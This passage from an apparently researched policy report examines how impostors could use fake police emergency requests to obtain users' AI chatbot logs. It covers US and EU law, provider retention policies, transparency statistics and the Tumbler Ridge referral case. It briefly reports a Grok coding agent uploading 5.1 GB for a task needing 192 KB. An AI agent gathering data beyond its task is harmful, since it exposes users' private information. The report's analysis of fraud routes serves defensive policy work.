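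Their answer on the word "solely" is less convincing. The condition continues "if the provider is not authorized" to access the content to provide other services. They take this to mean that the "solely" requirement no longer applies once a customer has given such permission. On that reading, customers who let a company do more with their messages would keep a protection that more cautious customers could lose. Congress probably did not intend this.

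The California Supreme Court (2026) granted review in September 2024 and still listed the case as pending on July 31, 2026. According to Horvitz & Levy's *The court's docket still has some old undecided cases* (2026), a supplemental brief was filed in August, but by September 8 the court had not sent the letter that precedes oral argument. Horvitz & Levy is a law firm that filed a brief in the case.

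Under California's court rules, the appeal court's opinion does not bind other courts while the review is pending. The California Supreme Court may decide the case without ruling on the theory, since it has agreed to consider whether the trial judge had good cause to allow the subpoena. Its decision will not bind federal courts, which interpret federal statutes for themselves.

The digital rights group EFF has warned the court that the theory would let companies voluntarily give the content of users' messages to other corporations. In a brief summarized in MLex's *Snap, Meta can't shield information because it's digital* (2025), Pina's lawyers say that the companies have misread the Act. Defendants are treated unfairly, because prosecutors can get a dead man's messages and they can't. But a special rule for defendants, which Pell and Salgado have since proposed, would fix this without lifting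 the ban on disclosure for everybody else.

### Would training on conversations trigger it?

Under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, the Act almost certainly does not cover customers' conversations with an AI assistant if the company trains its models on them. Training uses the content to improve the company's own product, which is one of the business purposes that can take content outside the Act.

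Training is harder to defend than the practices in the Pina case. A malware scan protects the customer whose messages the company scans, while training improves a model the company sells to everyone, and the customer who wrote the prompt may never notice the benefit. A judge could accept that security checks are part of the service and still find that training is not. The company's best reply is that a better model is a better processing service, so it uses the content only for processing.

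If a court did make protection depend on whether a company can use conversations for training, customers might be covered only if they had opted out in their account settings. The full version of the California theory could deny protection even to those customers, because AI companies also check conversations for misuse and might do so after a customer opts out.

### What judges decided in 2026

Several 2026 rulings dealt with chatbot records, but none settled whether the Act applies. On January 5, Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give news organizations and other copyright plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs. In weighing relevance against privacy, Stein thought users had a weaker privacy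 interest than people whose calls were secretly recorded, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*.

In February another New York federal judge, Jed Rakoff, decided in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, were not confidential. According to the law firm O'Melveny, Rakoff pointed to Anthropic's privacy policy, which lets the company train on conversations and disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. The question was whether the defendant could keep the documents from prosecutors as privileged, but the reasoning resembles the California theory in that the company's rights over the data reduced the user's.

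A state judge was more protective in *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a business dispute in Nassau County, New York. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and replies of a man who was representing himself. Justice Rhonda Fischer blocked the subpoena because the material was legal research and preparation for the lawsuit. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) says the plaintiffs plan to appeal. The SCA would help most against this kind of subpoena, which asks a provider for a customer's content, but Fischer's reasoning protects only people who use an assistant to prepare for litigation, not someone who asked about an illness.

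The Act allows disclosure with a customer's consent, so its protection also depends on whether users have already agreed to disclosure. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked a court in August to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that its terms and privacy policy told the plaintiff it might disclose prompts to third parties. If judges read such terms broadly, the Act could cover AI companies and still protect users very little. But users who accept the disclosures in a privacy policy have hardly agreed to let the company give their conversations to a criminal with a stolen police password.

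### What follows in an emergency

If the SCA applies, an AI company, like an email provider, may release a conversation only under one of the Act's exceptions. If the company gives a conversation to an impostor in a supposed emergency, it has probably broken the Act's ban on disclosure and would have to rely on the good-faith defence.

If the Act does not apply, neither its ban nor its defence applies. The company could then give a log to anyone without breaking this law, even without an emergency. Its own policy would still limit what it released, and OpenAI's policy requires a warrant for content outside emergencies. A user could sue for breach of contract if the company's terms had promised those limits. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers by breaking their published privacy promises.

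State law would also matter more. Pell and Salgado mention the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which generally requires police in that state to get a warrant for such data. Police who obtain it in an emergency must ask a court for approval within three court days. This requirement is useful against an officer who exaggerates an emergency, but not against an impostor, who will not ask a court for approval.

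The victim of a fake emergency request would not necessarily be worse off if the SCA did not cover her conversations. She would lose the right to sue under it, but the company would lose a defence that also defeats claims under other laws. She could then argue that the company was negligent under the ordinary standard of reasonable care. She would still have to persuade a court that the company owed her that care, and her contract might require arbitration or limit her damages.

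Coverage could also hinder the response to some genuine emergencies. The SCA's emergency exception does not cover foreign police, so if the Act applies to AI companies, they could not give a British detective looking for a suicidal teenager the teenager's recent conversations directly in response to an emergency request. Pervaiz (2026) also notes that the two provider definitions help to determine whom the government can compel under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law on collecting foreigners' communications from American companies. A ruling that applied the SCA to chatbots to protect privacy might therefore strengthen the case for compelling AI companies to assist with surveillance.

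An AI company has to write its emergency procedures before any court answers the question. The prudent assumption is that the ban applies and the defence does not. The company would then release content only when the emergency exception's conditions are met, and would check the requester's identity carefully because it could not count on the defence to excuse a mistake. The opposite assumption would be reckless, because the company could be liable under the Act for releasing conversations it thought it was free to release.

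The Fourth Amendment offers little help against impostors because it restricts the government, not criminals or private companies. It matters more for requests from real police. Under the third-party doctrine, people can lose constitutional protection for information they share with a company, but the Supreme Court limited that doctrine in its 2018 *Carpenter* decision on phone locations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*. Panelists quoted by Perkins Coie argued that conversations with an assistant deserve at least as much protection as a record of someone's movements. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they make Google hand over location data for phones near a crime scene, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The ruling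 supports the panelists' argument but doesn't settle it. Even if they are right, police do not need a warrant in a true emergency.

### Europe

OpenAI serves people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, and Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Police in France or Germany would therefore normally address a request to the provider's Irish company. The main law governing its response is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which clearly covers personal data in chatbot conversations because it applies to personal data of almost any kind.

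The GDPR permits a company to disclose data when this is necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", for example when a life is in danger. Like the American exception, it allows disclosure but does not require it. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health information, which conversation logs often contain. A company can then rely on vital interests only if the person the data describe is physically or legally unable to consent. This covers an unconscious patient but not a suspect who would refuse, so the company would need another legal ground to disclose the suspect's sensitive data.

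European law is much tougher than American law on companies that hand data to an impostor. It treats the disclosure as a personal data breach, which the company must normally report to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The company must also tell the affected person if the risk to them is high. Victims can claim compensation unless the company proves that it was in no way responsible, which would be difficult if it had skipped a callback to verify the request.

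The EU has also created a compulsory route for criminal investigations. The e-Evidence Regulation (2023/1543), which has applied since August 18, 2026, lets an authority in one participating country directly order a service provider in another to produce data. The provider normally has ten days to comply, but only eight hours in an emergency. The Regulation defines an emergency as an imminent threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety, or to critical infrastructure whose failure would endanger people.

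Impostors could have exploited the short deadline, but the Regulation also calls for authorities and companies to exchange orders through a secure system instead of ordinary email. If the system is unavailable, the authority must use another method that lets the company establish that the order is authentic.

A judge or court must also issue or approve any order for content, even in an emergency. Police can sometimes demand basic subscriber details before getting approval, but they must seek it within 48 hours and delete the data if they do not get it. To obtain a conversation log with a fake emergency order, a criminal would therefore have to forge a judicial order as well as impersonate a police officer, and send the order through a channel the criminal did not control.

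The Regulation may not cover AI assistants. It applies to services that let users communicate with one another, and to services that store or process data for users if storage is a "defining component" of the service. A chatbot does not connect users with one another, and a company could argue that storage is incidental to what it sells. That argument gets weaker as assistants keep longer histories and remember more about their users, but coverage is still open to dispute, as it is under the American Act.

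The Regulation also covers only criminal proceedings and the enforcement of sentences. If an adult goes missing and nobody suspects a crime, police cannot use it and must instead make a voluntary request under the GDPR. An impostor can invent a missing person as easily as a kidnapping, so voluntary requests will remain attractive to criminals in Europe.

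## What do AI companies keep, and what would one disclosure reveal?

Whichever laws turn out to cover AI assistants, the damage from a fake emergency request depends partly on how much data the company has kept, as it did at Revolut. By default, AI assistant providers keep nearly everything users type, along with the replies. This lets users return to old conversations and makes misuse easier to investigate.

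### How long conversations last

The table gives the rules for personal accounts. The ChatGPT rules come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the Claude rules from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and the Gemini rules from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Meta sets no fixed period. *Retention of Personal Data* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes Meta's policy of deciding "on a case-by-case basis". The Grok rules come from xAI's consumer FAQ (2025), and ConductAtlas found the same 30-day deletion rule in xAI's May 2026 privacy policy.

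| Assistant | Saved chats | Deleted and temporary chats | What can last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Data OpenAI needs for security or legal reasons |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them | Deleted chats gone within 30 days | Chats flagged for breaking the rules, up to 2 years; feedback, 5 years; de-identified training data, up to 5 years |
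| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Temporary chats gone after 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have seen, up to 3 years |
| Copilot | 18 months in the older app; no period given for the new one | Users can delete chats; no period given | No period given |
| Meta AI | Until the user deletes them | Incognito chats never saved | Meta decides case by case |
| Grok | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Data the company needs for safety, security or legal reasons |

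Few people probably delete their old chats. Someone who opened a ChatGPT account soon after its launch in late 2022 and never cleared it could have four years of conversations stored. A Gemini user who kept the default settings would have a year and a half.

Microsoft began moving people and their old chats to a new Copilot app on August 18, 2026. Microsoft says the app keeps earlier conversations so that people can return to them, but it sets no time limit. Meta tells users that deleted chats will disappear from their history, but doesn't say when it erases them from its own systems.

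How much a fake emergency request can reveal depends heavily on whether the company can still connect old data to a person. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers, and Anthropic keeps its long-term training data in de-identified form. An employee answering a request about a named user should not be able to find those copies, although the text of a chat may still contain a name or an address.

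Flagged chats are more of a worry. Anthropic keeps them for up to two years, and their automated safety scores for up to seven. It does this so that it can act against people who break its rules, which it could hardly do without knowing whose chats they were. The conversations a user would most like to erase may be kept longest, and some will have been flagged by mistake, such as a novelist's draft of a murder scene.

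OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google stores temporary chats with the user's account for 72 hours, partly in case its systems fail. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, the company processes Incognito Chat conversations in a secure environment that it cannot see into, and does not save them. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* notes that the announcement does not explain how Meta would handle legal holds, which are duties to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. If the announcement is accurate, Meta would have no conversations to preserve or to give to an impostor.

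Business accounts follow different rules, which the customer often sets. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), a notice about the lawsuit described below, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces decide how long to keep chats. Many businesses instead connect their own software to a model through an API. OpenAI normally deletes their prompts and replies after 30 days, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same period. ConductAtlas quotes a similar 30-day rule from Grok's business terms. Microsoft stores employees' exchanges with the business version of Copilot alongside the organization's other data, where administrators can search them.

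Some businesses had agreements under which an AI company stored nothing. Anthropic no longer honours these for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), in force since June 9, it keeps even these customers' prompts and replies for 30 days, because some attacks show up only across many requests. By default no employee can read the data. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer gets access, and reviewers cannot alter the log. The reason for the change is serious, but an impostor can now ask for records that did not exist before.

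### Why a deleted chat may still exist

A court can make a company keep data it would otherwise erase. In 2025, in the copyright case that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep consumer ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, and most API data indefinitely. The order did not affect Enterprise or Edu accounts, or API customers with zero-data-retention agreements.

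OpenAI appealed, calling the demand sweeping and unnecessary. Its duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. In October, OpenAI said the Times still wanted data from April to September of that year, and that OpenAI would keep storing a limited set of that data. Conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were no longer covered.

A person in Ohio who deleted a chat in May 2025 would have expected it to be gone by the end of June, yet OpenAI may still have had it that autumn. OpenAI says it stores this data separately, lets only a small legal and security team open it, and can use it only to meet legal obligations. Taken literally, this rules out emergency disclosures, which are voluntary. But if police said that a kidnapper's deleted chats might show where a child was, OpenAI would have a strong reason to look anyway.

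A preservation request from the police has a similar effect on a single account. OpenAI honours a valid request for the usual 90 days and allows one extension of the same length. If a user deletes a chat and the request arrives four weeks later, just before the chat would have disappeared, the chat could survive for nearly seven months after deletion.

An employee who believed a fake emergency request could presumably find the preserved copy while it exists. OpenAI says it may tell users about a preservation request "when circumstances warrant", so some users will not know that their deleted chats still exist.

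### How personal the logs are

In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak, More and colleagues looked for private details in chats between members of the public and OpenAI's models. The users had agreed to let researchers collect the chats in return for free access. Personally identifiable information appeared even in tasks that don't sound personal, including 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of requests to edit code. People who want a letter translated tend to paste in the whole letter, including the names and address at the top.

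The same study found that searching for names and numbers misses much of what is sensitive. Users described their sexual preferences and drug habits in detail without identifying themselves. Leaving out their names would not protect them from a fake emergency request, because the impostor already has a name or email address and the company hands over the conversations from the matching account.

These users knew that researchers were collecting their chats, so people who feel alone with an assistant may write more freely. But a count of names can include public figures and fictional characters, so not every name counted reveals something about the user.

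Company studies suggest intimate conversations make up a small share of the total. Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used software to classify about 1.1 million sampled conversations so that nobody had to read them. About 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, and almost 6 percent concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude were emotional or personal, and companionship and role-play together made up less than half a percent.

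By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT some 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. At that rate, those percentages mean the average user would write about 25 messages a year on relationships or personal reflection and about 75 on health and self-care, and an extortionist may need only one of them. Many users write nothing personal, though, while some confide in an assistant every night. OpenAI and Anthropic had some reason to welcome low percentages, because critics were worried about people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. But the percentages are plausible, given how many people use assistants mainly for writing and looking things up.

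The companies expect people to write things they would not want others to read. Google asks Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Microsoft gives a similar warning for the older Copilot app and mentions health, religion and sexual orientation. The warning about health is hard to take seriously because Microsoft also offers Copilot Health, an optional feature that works better the more a user tells it and can draw on medical records and data from wearable devices.

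Some logs have already become public through the courts. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reported in August that The Washington Post had found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The total is probably higher, because much of the evidence in lawsuits and investigations never becomes public. These cases are examples of what lawyers and police have found worth using, but with more than a billion people using AI, 12 cases are too few to tell how often logs contain anything damaging.

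In one case, a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had harmed his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In October 2024 he had told the assistant that his father expected a million-dollar settlement and had wondered what would make him happy if that didn't. He wanted to know what his father meant. One of the teenager's lawyers said that the messages did not affect the outcome, and that a 15-year-old may type things into a chatbot that he would not tell a therapist, a parent or a friend.

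In the other case that TechSpot describes, a Florida man had repeatedly told ChatGPT about plans to harm a former girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, and local police identified her. Prosecutors charged him with stalking and making electronic threats, and he pleaded guilty. A log can therefore hold a great deal about someone who wrote none of it. Since a revision in December 2025, Facebook's privacy policy has covered what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, according to Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

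### What memories, files and connected accounts add

Many assistants now save short notes about the user and use them in later conversations. Microsoft says that Copilot remembers details such as a person's name, interests and goals, and that it tries to leave out sensitive subjects. Notes like these would let an impostor learn about the user without reading months of chats.

Saved memories also make it harder for a company to limit what it releases. OpenAI expects an emergency data request to specify a time period, so a careful reviewer might release only the last two days of conversation. But a note in the account's memory may summarize something the user wrote two years ago. A temporary chat can also contain old details, since OpenAI lets users choose whether it may draw on their existing memories.

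Some of the notes will be wrong. The memory in the business version of Copilot includes details inferred from past chats, according to a development plan from Microsoft (2026). If a woman asks several questions about Parkinson's disease because her father has it, an assistant might record the illness as hers, and a stranger reading the note would have no reason to doubt it. Microsoft stores these notes in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox and is developing a way for employers to keep old versions for investigations.

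Uploaded files can be more damaging than anything the user types, because they are often the original documents. People upload leases, blood test results and letters from the tax office for an assistant to explain. In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation does not delete a file that the user has saved separately, so the user may wrongly believe the document is gone. Microsoft is moving files from the older Copilot app to OneDrive, its general storage service, where they will be stored with the user's other files.

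When ChatGPT uses information from a connected account, such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, OpenAI stores that information with the conversation, according to its article *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*. Disconnecting the app stops future access but does not remove information ChatGPT has already used. Someone who asks ChatGPT to summarize emails from a divorce lawyer may therefore leave parts of them with OpenAI as well as the email provider.

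Agents, assistants that carry out tasks in a browser or other programs, can collect much more. Google says that Gemini may gather contacts, call and message logs, screen captures, and cookies with login information, which keep a person signed in to a website, depending on how the person uses it. In the United States, people can import their browsing history, passwords and payment details from Microsoft's Edge browser into the new Copilot app.

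Users can't easily tell how much data an agent takes, even when the task is small. In one test, a coding agent from SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). A single test doesn't show how often this happened. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, said it would delete everything users had uploaded until then.

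A company that holds all this would not necessarily release it. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarizes a discussion organized by the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups. In that discussion, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organization, said that governments can get only data that a company has kept and can link to a particular user. Some of that data may also be irrelevant to the request. Google might hold someone's login cookies, but an employee who thought he was helping to find a missing person would have no good reason to send them.

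### One person, three companies

An invented example shows how providers differ. Marta left a violent husband in the spring and moved to another city with her daughter. She has a new mobile number and a ten-year-old email account. Most evenings she talks to an AI assistant that she has connected to her email. An impostor sends fake emergency requests to her phone company, her email provider and the AI company. Each one believes the request and releases everything it has about her from the past month.

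| Company | What it could release | Use to a stalker | Use to an extortionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company | Her address and new number, the numbers she calls, the location of her phone | Finding her home and contacting the people around her | Making threats that mention her family and her street |
| Email provider | Account details and a month of messages, including some from her landlord, her bank and the school | Learning which school her daughter attends and when Marta has appointments | Threatening to publish private messages |
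| AI assistant | Account details, a month of conversations, saved memories, her uploaded lease and the emails it has summarized | Learning what she expects him to do and how she plans to respond | Learning what she is ashamed of and who must not find out |

The phone company's data would put Marta in the most immediate danger, because her husband could use it to get to her door that night. The stalker who deceived Verizon needed little more than an address and some call logs. An AI company may not know where she lives unless she has mentioned it or uploaded a document such as her lease.

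The conversation log would help someone control Marta over a longer period. She has asked the assistant whether a judge could take her daughter away because of the antidepressants she took after the birth. She has asked for help with a statement to the family court, and the first draft includes an admission she later removed. She has also asked what to do if her husband turns up at the school. Her husband could tell from the log which threat was most likely to make her come back.

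An extortionist who had never met Marta could use the same log. A secret is worth money to a criminal only if the victim is afraid of someone learning it. Identifying that person from an inbox can take a long search, but Marta has already told the assistant who it is.

The example is a deliberately severe case. Many people ask an assistant only for recipes and help with spreadsheets, and their logs would reveal little of interest. The example also assumes that all three companies release everything they have, whereas in most known frauds companies released only account details. An AI company that followed the emergency exception closely would ask how a month of conversation could help avert the danger, and might send the impostor at most an address and some login records, which would still be enough to find her.

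### The comparison with email and search

Email providers and search engines have held intimate records for decades, so it is fair to ask whether conversation logs add much. Disclosing an inbox is in some ways worse than disclosing a conversation log, because the inbox may go back twenty years, shows which bank, doctor and employer a person has, and includes what other people wrote to the owner in confidence. People were also typing their symptoms into search engines long before they could ask a chatbot.

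A search usually shows only that somebody looked something up. A person who searches for the name of an antidepressant may be a patient, a worried parent or a student. In a conversation, the user tends to explain the situation because a fuller explanation gets a better answer, and the assistant's follow-up questions draw out more. O'Shaughnessy says, more cautiously, that users sometimes share more in these conversations than they would with a search engine. A proper test would compare the number of sensitive facts in the same people's inboxes, searches and conversations. Without one, the claim rests on what is known about how people use these services.

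A log may also be quicker to exploit than an inbox, which is mostly receipts and newsletters. That difference is smaller than it was a few years ago, because anyone can now ask an AI model to sort through ten years of email.

Even if email is just as revealing, releasing a conversation log is no less harmful, and companies have good reason to be equally careful with both. The records are also becoming less separate. Google holds many people's email, searches and Gemini chats, and Gemini can draw on a user's search history. When someone connects an assistant made by one company to an email account run by another, a fake request to the first company could produce parts of the inbox without the email provider's reviewers seeing a request.

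## How exposed are AI conversation logs today?

No public report describes a fake emergency request that obtained anyone's conversations with an AI assistant. This is some evidence that none has succeeded, since the people who boasted about fooling Charter and Revolut would probably have boasted about obtaining ChatGPT conversations too. But the evidence is limited, because until recently hardly anyone sent AI companies emergency data requests, real or fake.

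### What the AI companies report

OpenAI received one emergency request in the second half of 2024 and disclosed data in response. It received ten in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data once. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 for the first half of 2026 but doesn't give their outcomes. Anthropic received no emergency requests in 2025.

The table compares these counts with those for requests backed by legal process. The number in brackets is how many requests led to a disclosure, where the company reports it.

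| Company | Period | Emergency requests | Requests for non-content data | Requests for content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–December 2024 | 1 (1) | 57 (43) | 13 (10) |
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 10 (1) | 224 (146) | 75 (62) |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 28 | 620 | 146 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 0 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) |

OpenAI granted one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025, while Apple provided data for 79 percent of its emergency requests in the same six months. OpenAI disclosed data for 83 percent of the content requests that came with legal process, so it was not reluctant in general. Ten requests are too few to prove that its reviewers are strict. Some officers may have asked about people who had no account, or described a danger that left time to get a warrant. Some of the nine refused requests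 may also have been fakes, but OpenAI doesn't give its reasons for refusing.

It is also unclear whether the two emergency disclosures in the table included any conversations. OpenAI counts requests for content separately from requests for account details when they come through legal process, but it doesn't separate emergency requests this way. It may have released only a name and an address in both cases.

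Emergency requests to OpenAI almost tripled between late 2025 and early 2026, and so did requests for non-content data. Police seem to be learning that AI companies hold useful records, and they are making every type of request more often. OpenAI's numbers are still tiny next to a phone company's. Verizon received 1,250 emergency requests for each one that OpenAI received in the first half of 2026.

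Anthropic's count of zero may be out of date. Its transparency hub, as updated on July 23, 2026, included the number of accounts banned in the first half of the year, but its newest report on government requests still covered late 2025. In late 2025, police sent Anthropic seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts, so some investigators were willing to have the data saved first and seek legal process afterwards.

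Companies that sell an assistant alongside many other products are much harder to assess. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* combines requests about all its consumer services, such as Outlook, OneDrive and Xbox, and has no separate count for Copilot. Meta and Google don't count requests about their assistants separately either, so nobody outside these companies can tell how many requests produced Copilot, Meta AI or Gemini conversations.

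No comparable figures appear to be public for xAI's Grok or for companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Companion apps deserve more attention than they get because personal conversation is their whole purpose, whereas it is a small share of what people write to ChatGPT or Claude. A companion app may also be run by a small start-up that has never dealt with a police request and has no staff on duty at night to check one.

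### What officers must provide, and when users find out

OpenAI requires an officer to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to get legal process, specify the data and the period, and explain how the data would avert the harm. An impostor can make all this up, but a longer story gives the reviewer more to check. Requiring the officer to explain how the data would avert the harm also gives the reviewer a reason to refuse to release data that would not help.

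OpenAI's policy directs all government requests, in both the United States and Europe, to the Kodex portal. If OpenAI follows the policy, a criminal who has hijacked a police mailbox also needs a working Kodex account. Those are harder to get, though criminals have gained access to some. The policy does not mention callbacks. OpenAI may make them anyway, or it may rely on Kodex to verify the officer's identity.

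Anthropic's *Law Enforcement Requests* asks officers to write by email and include an official agency address, a contact person and a phone number. It does not mention a portal, so Anthropic's own staff probably have to check each officer's identity. Anthropic received only 29 requests in the second half of 2025, including preservation requests, or about one a week, so its staff had time to call every agency. Email would become a more serious weakness if the number of requests grew as quickly as OpenAI's has.

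The companies also set slightly different thresholds. OpenAI requires a danger of death or serious physical injury and a belief that the data is necessary to prevent it. Anthropic makes an exception for an emergency that may result in "imminent physical harm or death" if the information may avert it, so the harm must be imminent but need not be serious. A reviewer would probably reach the same decision under either rule in most cases.

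Anthropic's consumer privacy policy is broader than its rule for government requests. ConductAtlas compared the version that took effect on July 8, 2026 with the one before it. The older version allowed disclosure to protect someone's health and safety, among other purposes. The new one lets Anthropic share personal data with the authorities or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person "or to property". Anthropic said the change clarified when it may share data. If the SCA covers Claude, a threat to property would still not meet the law's emergency exception. Anthropic's reviewers presumably still follow the narrower rule for government requests, but a user who reads only the privacy policy would expect less protection.

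Microsoft says it discloses customer data only when the law compels it to. This principle probably describes how it handles ordinary legal demands, since Microsoft also mentions that British authorities can seek emergency disclosures. Taken literally, the principle would rule out granting emergency data requests, because they aren't legally binding.

Business customers have extra protection at some companies. Microsoft tries to send police to the employer whose data they want, and Anthropic generally does the same. Microsoft received only 190 law enforcement requests about enterprise customers in the second half of 2025. In 96 of those cases, Microsoft rejected the request, found no data or redirected the police, or the police withdrew the request. An employer can ask the employee's manager whether the story in a request makes sense, which Microsoft cannot easily do. However, an employer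 that has never seen an emergency data request may be easier to frighten.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promise to tell users about government requests for their data, but all three make exceptions for emergencies. OpenAI may choose not to notify a user if doing so could put someone in danger. Anthropic's exceptions include emergencies and cases in which a child is at risk. A fake emergency request therefore also gives the company a reason not to tell the user. Apple limits the delay to 90 days in most cases, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a deadline for telling users about an emergency disclosure.

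### Tumbler Ridge and the pressure to disclose

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she had opened another, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

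About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed her conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and some recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The company's leaders decided not to call the police because they concluded that the case did not meet their threshold for a credible and imminent threat, according to The Next Web (2026), which cites reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The provincial government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence.

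OpenAI has since made it easier for information to reach the police. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police forces so that it could quickly report possible violence. A copy of the letter in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, also describes new criteria for such reports, which OpenAI refined with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, from April 2026, says the company notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time.

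OpenAI made more than 200 of these referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to an arrest. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including referral numbers in it. It made referrals at about 14 times the rate at which governments sent it emergency requests earlier in the year, so it now usually acts on its own initiative when it alerts police to a danger.

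One referral led to the arrest of a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI gave the information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, and a condition of his release was that he stay away from his son. He denies the accusation through his lawyer, who argues that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could have misread a remark that ChatGPT had prompted.

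A referral does not in itself give an impostor an opening, because the company chooses whom to contact. It also uses a channel the company already trusts, unlike a message from an unknown police station. OpenAI's direct contacts in Canada could also help it check emergency requests from Canadian police, if the reviewers who handle those requests can use them.

The larger effect may be on the people who decide whether to disclose. A company that refuses an emergency data request has faced little legal risk in the United States. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits concern a failure to volunteer information rather than a refused request, but a reviewer who reads that a teenager is about to attack a school will know that OpenAI was sued. If the plaintiffs win, a company's lawyers may well advise its reviewers to disclose whenever they are in doubt. That would help in many real emergencies, but it would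 also make a convincing fake request about a school shooting more likely to succeed.

Someone could also use the referral system for swatting. They could impersonate another person and make violent threats to ChatGPT so that OpenAI unknowingly prompts police to raid that person's home. Futurism asked OpenAI how it guards against this and had not received an answer. The article does not report an actual case, but the concern is reasonable because the same kinds of criminals who send fake emergency requests have a long history of swatting.

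### What an impostor would have to get right

To obtain a conversation log, an impostor must know which account to ask about and get the request accepted. The reviewer must then believe the emergency is real and agree to release conversations as well as account details. The log must also still exist.

Identifying the account is usually easy, because people tend to sign up with an email address that their friends, colleagues and former partners also know. The impostor does have to guess which assistant the person uses, and a wrong guess produces nothing. An account can also be traced from what its owner wrote. Homeland Security obtained a warrant this way in 2025, after a suspect told an undercover agent about specific prompts he had written. According to Stanford CIS, two of those prompts were enough for a warrant covering his name, payment data and other conversations. A company would have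 far less reason to identify a user this way without a judge's approval.

The logs are also usually still available to hand over, because ChatGPT, Claude and Grok keep chats until the user deletes them. People who use temporary chats or regularly clear their history are much better protected.

Most of the protection must therefore come from checking the officer's identity, judging the emergency and limiting what the company releases. These checks are not independent, because a reviewer who is convinced that the sender is a detective will probably believe the detective's story, and may then release whatever the story seems to call for. If each check independently stopped half of all fakes, one in eight would get past all three. If all three stopped the same half, the other half would succeed. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between, and would be higher if the criminal controlled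 a genuine police account.

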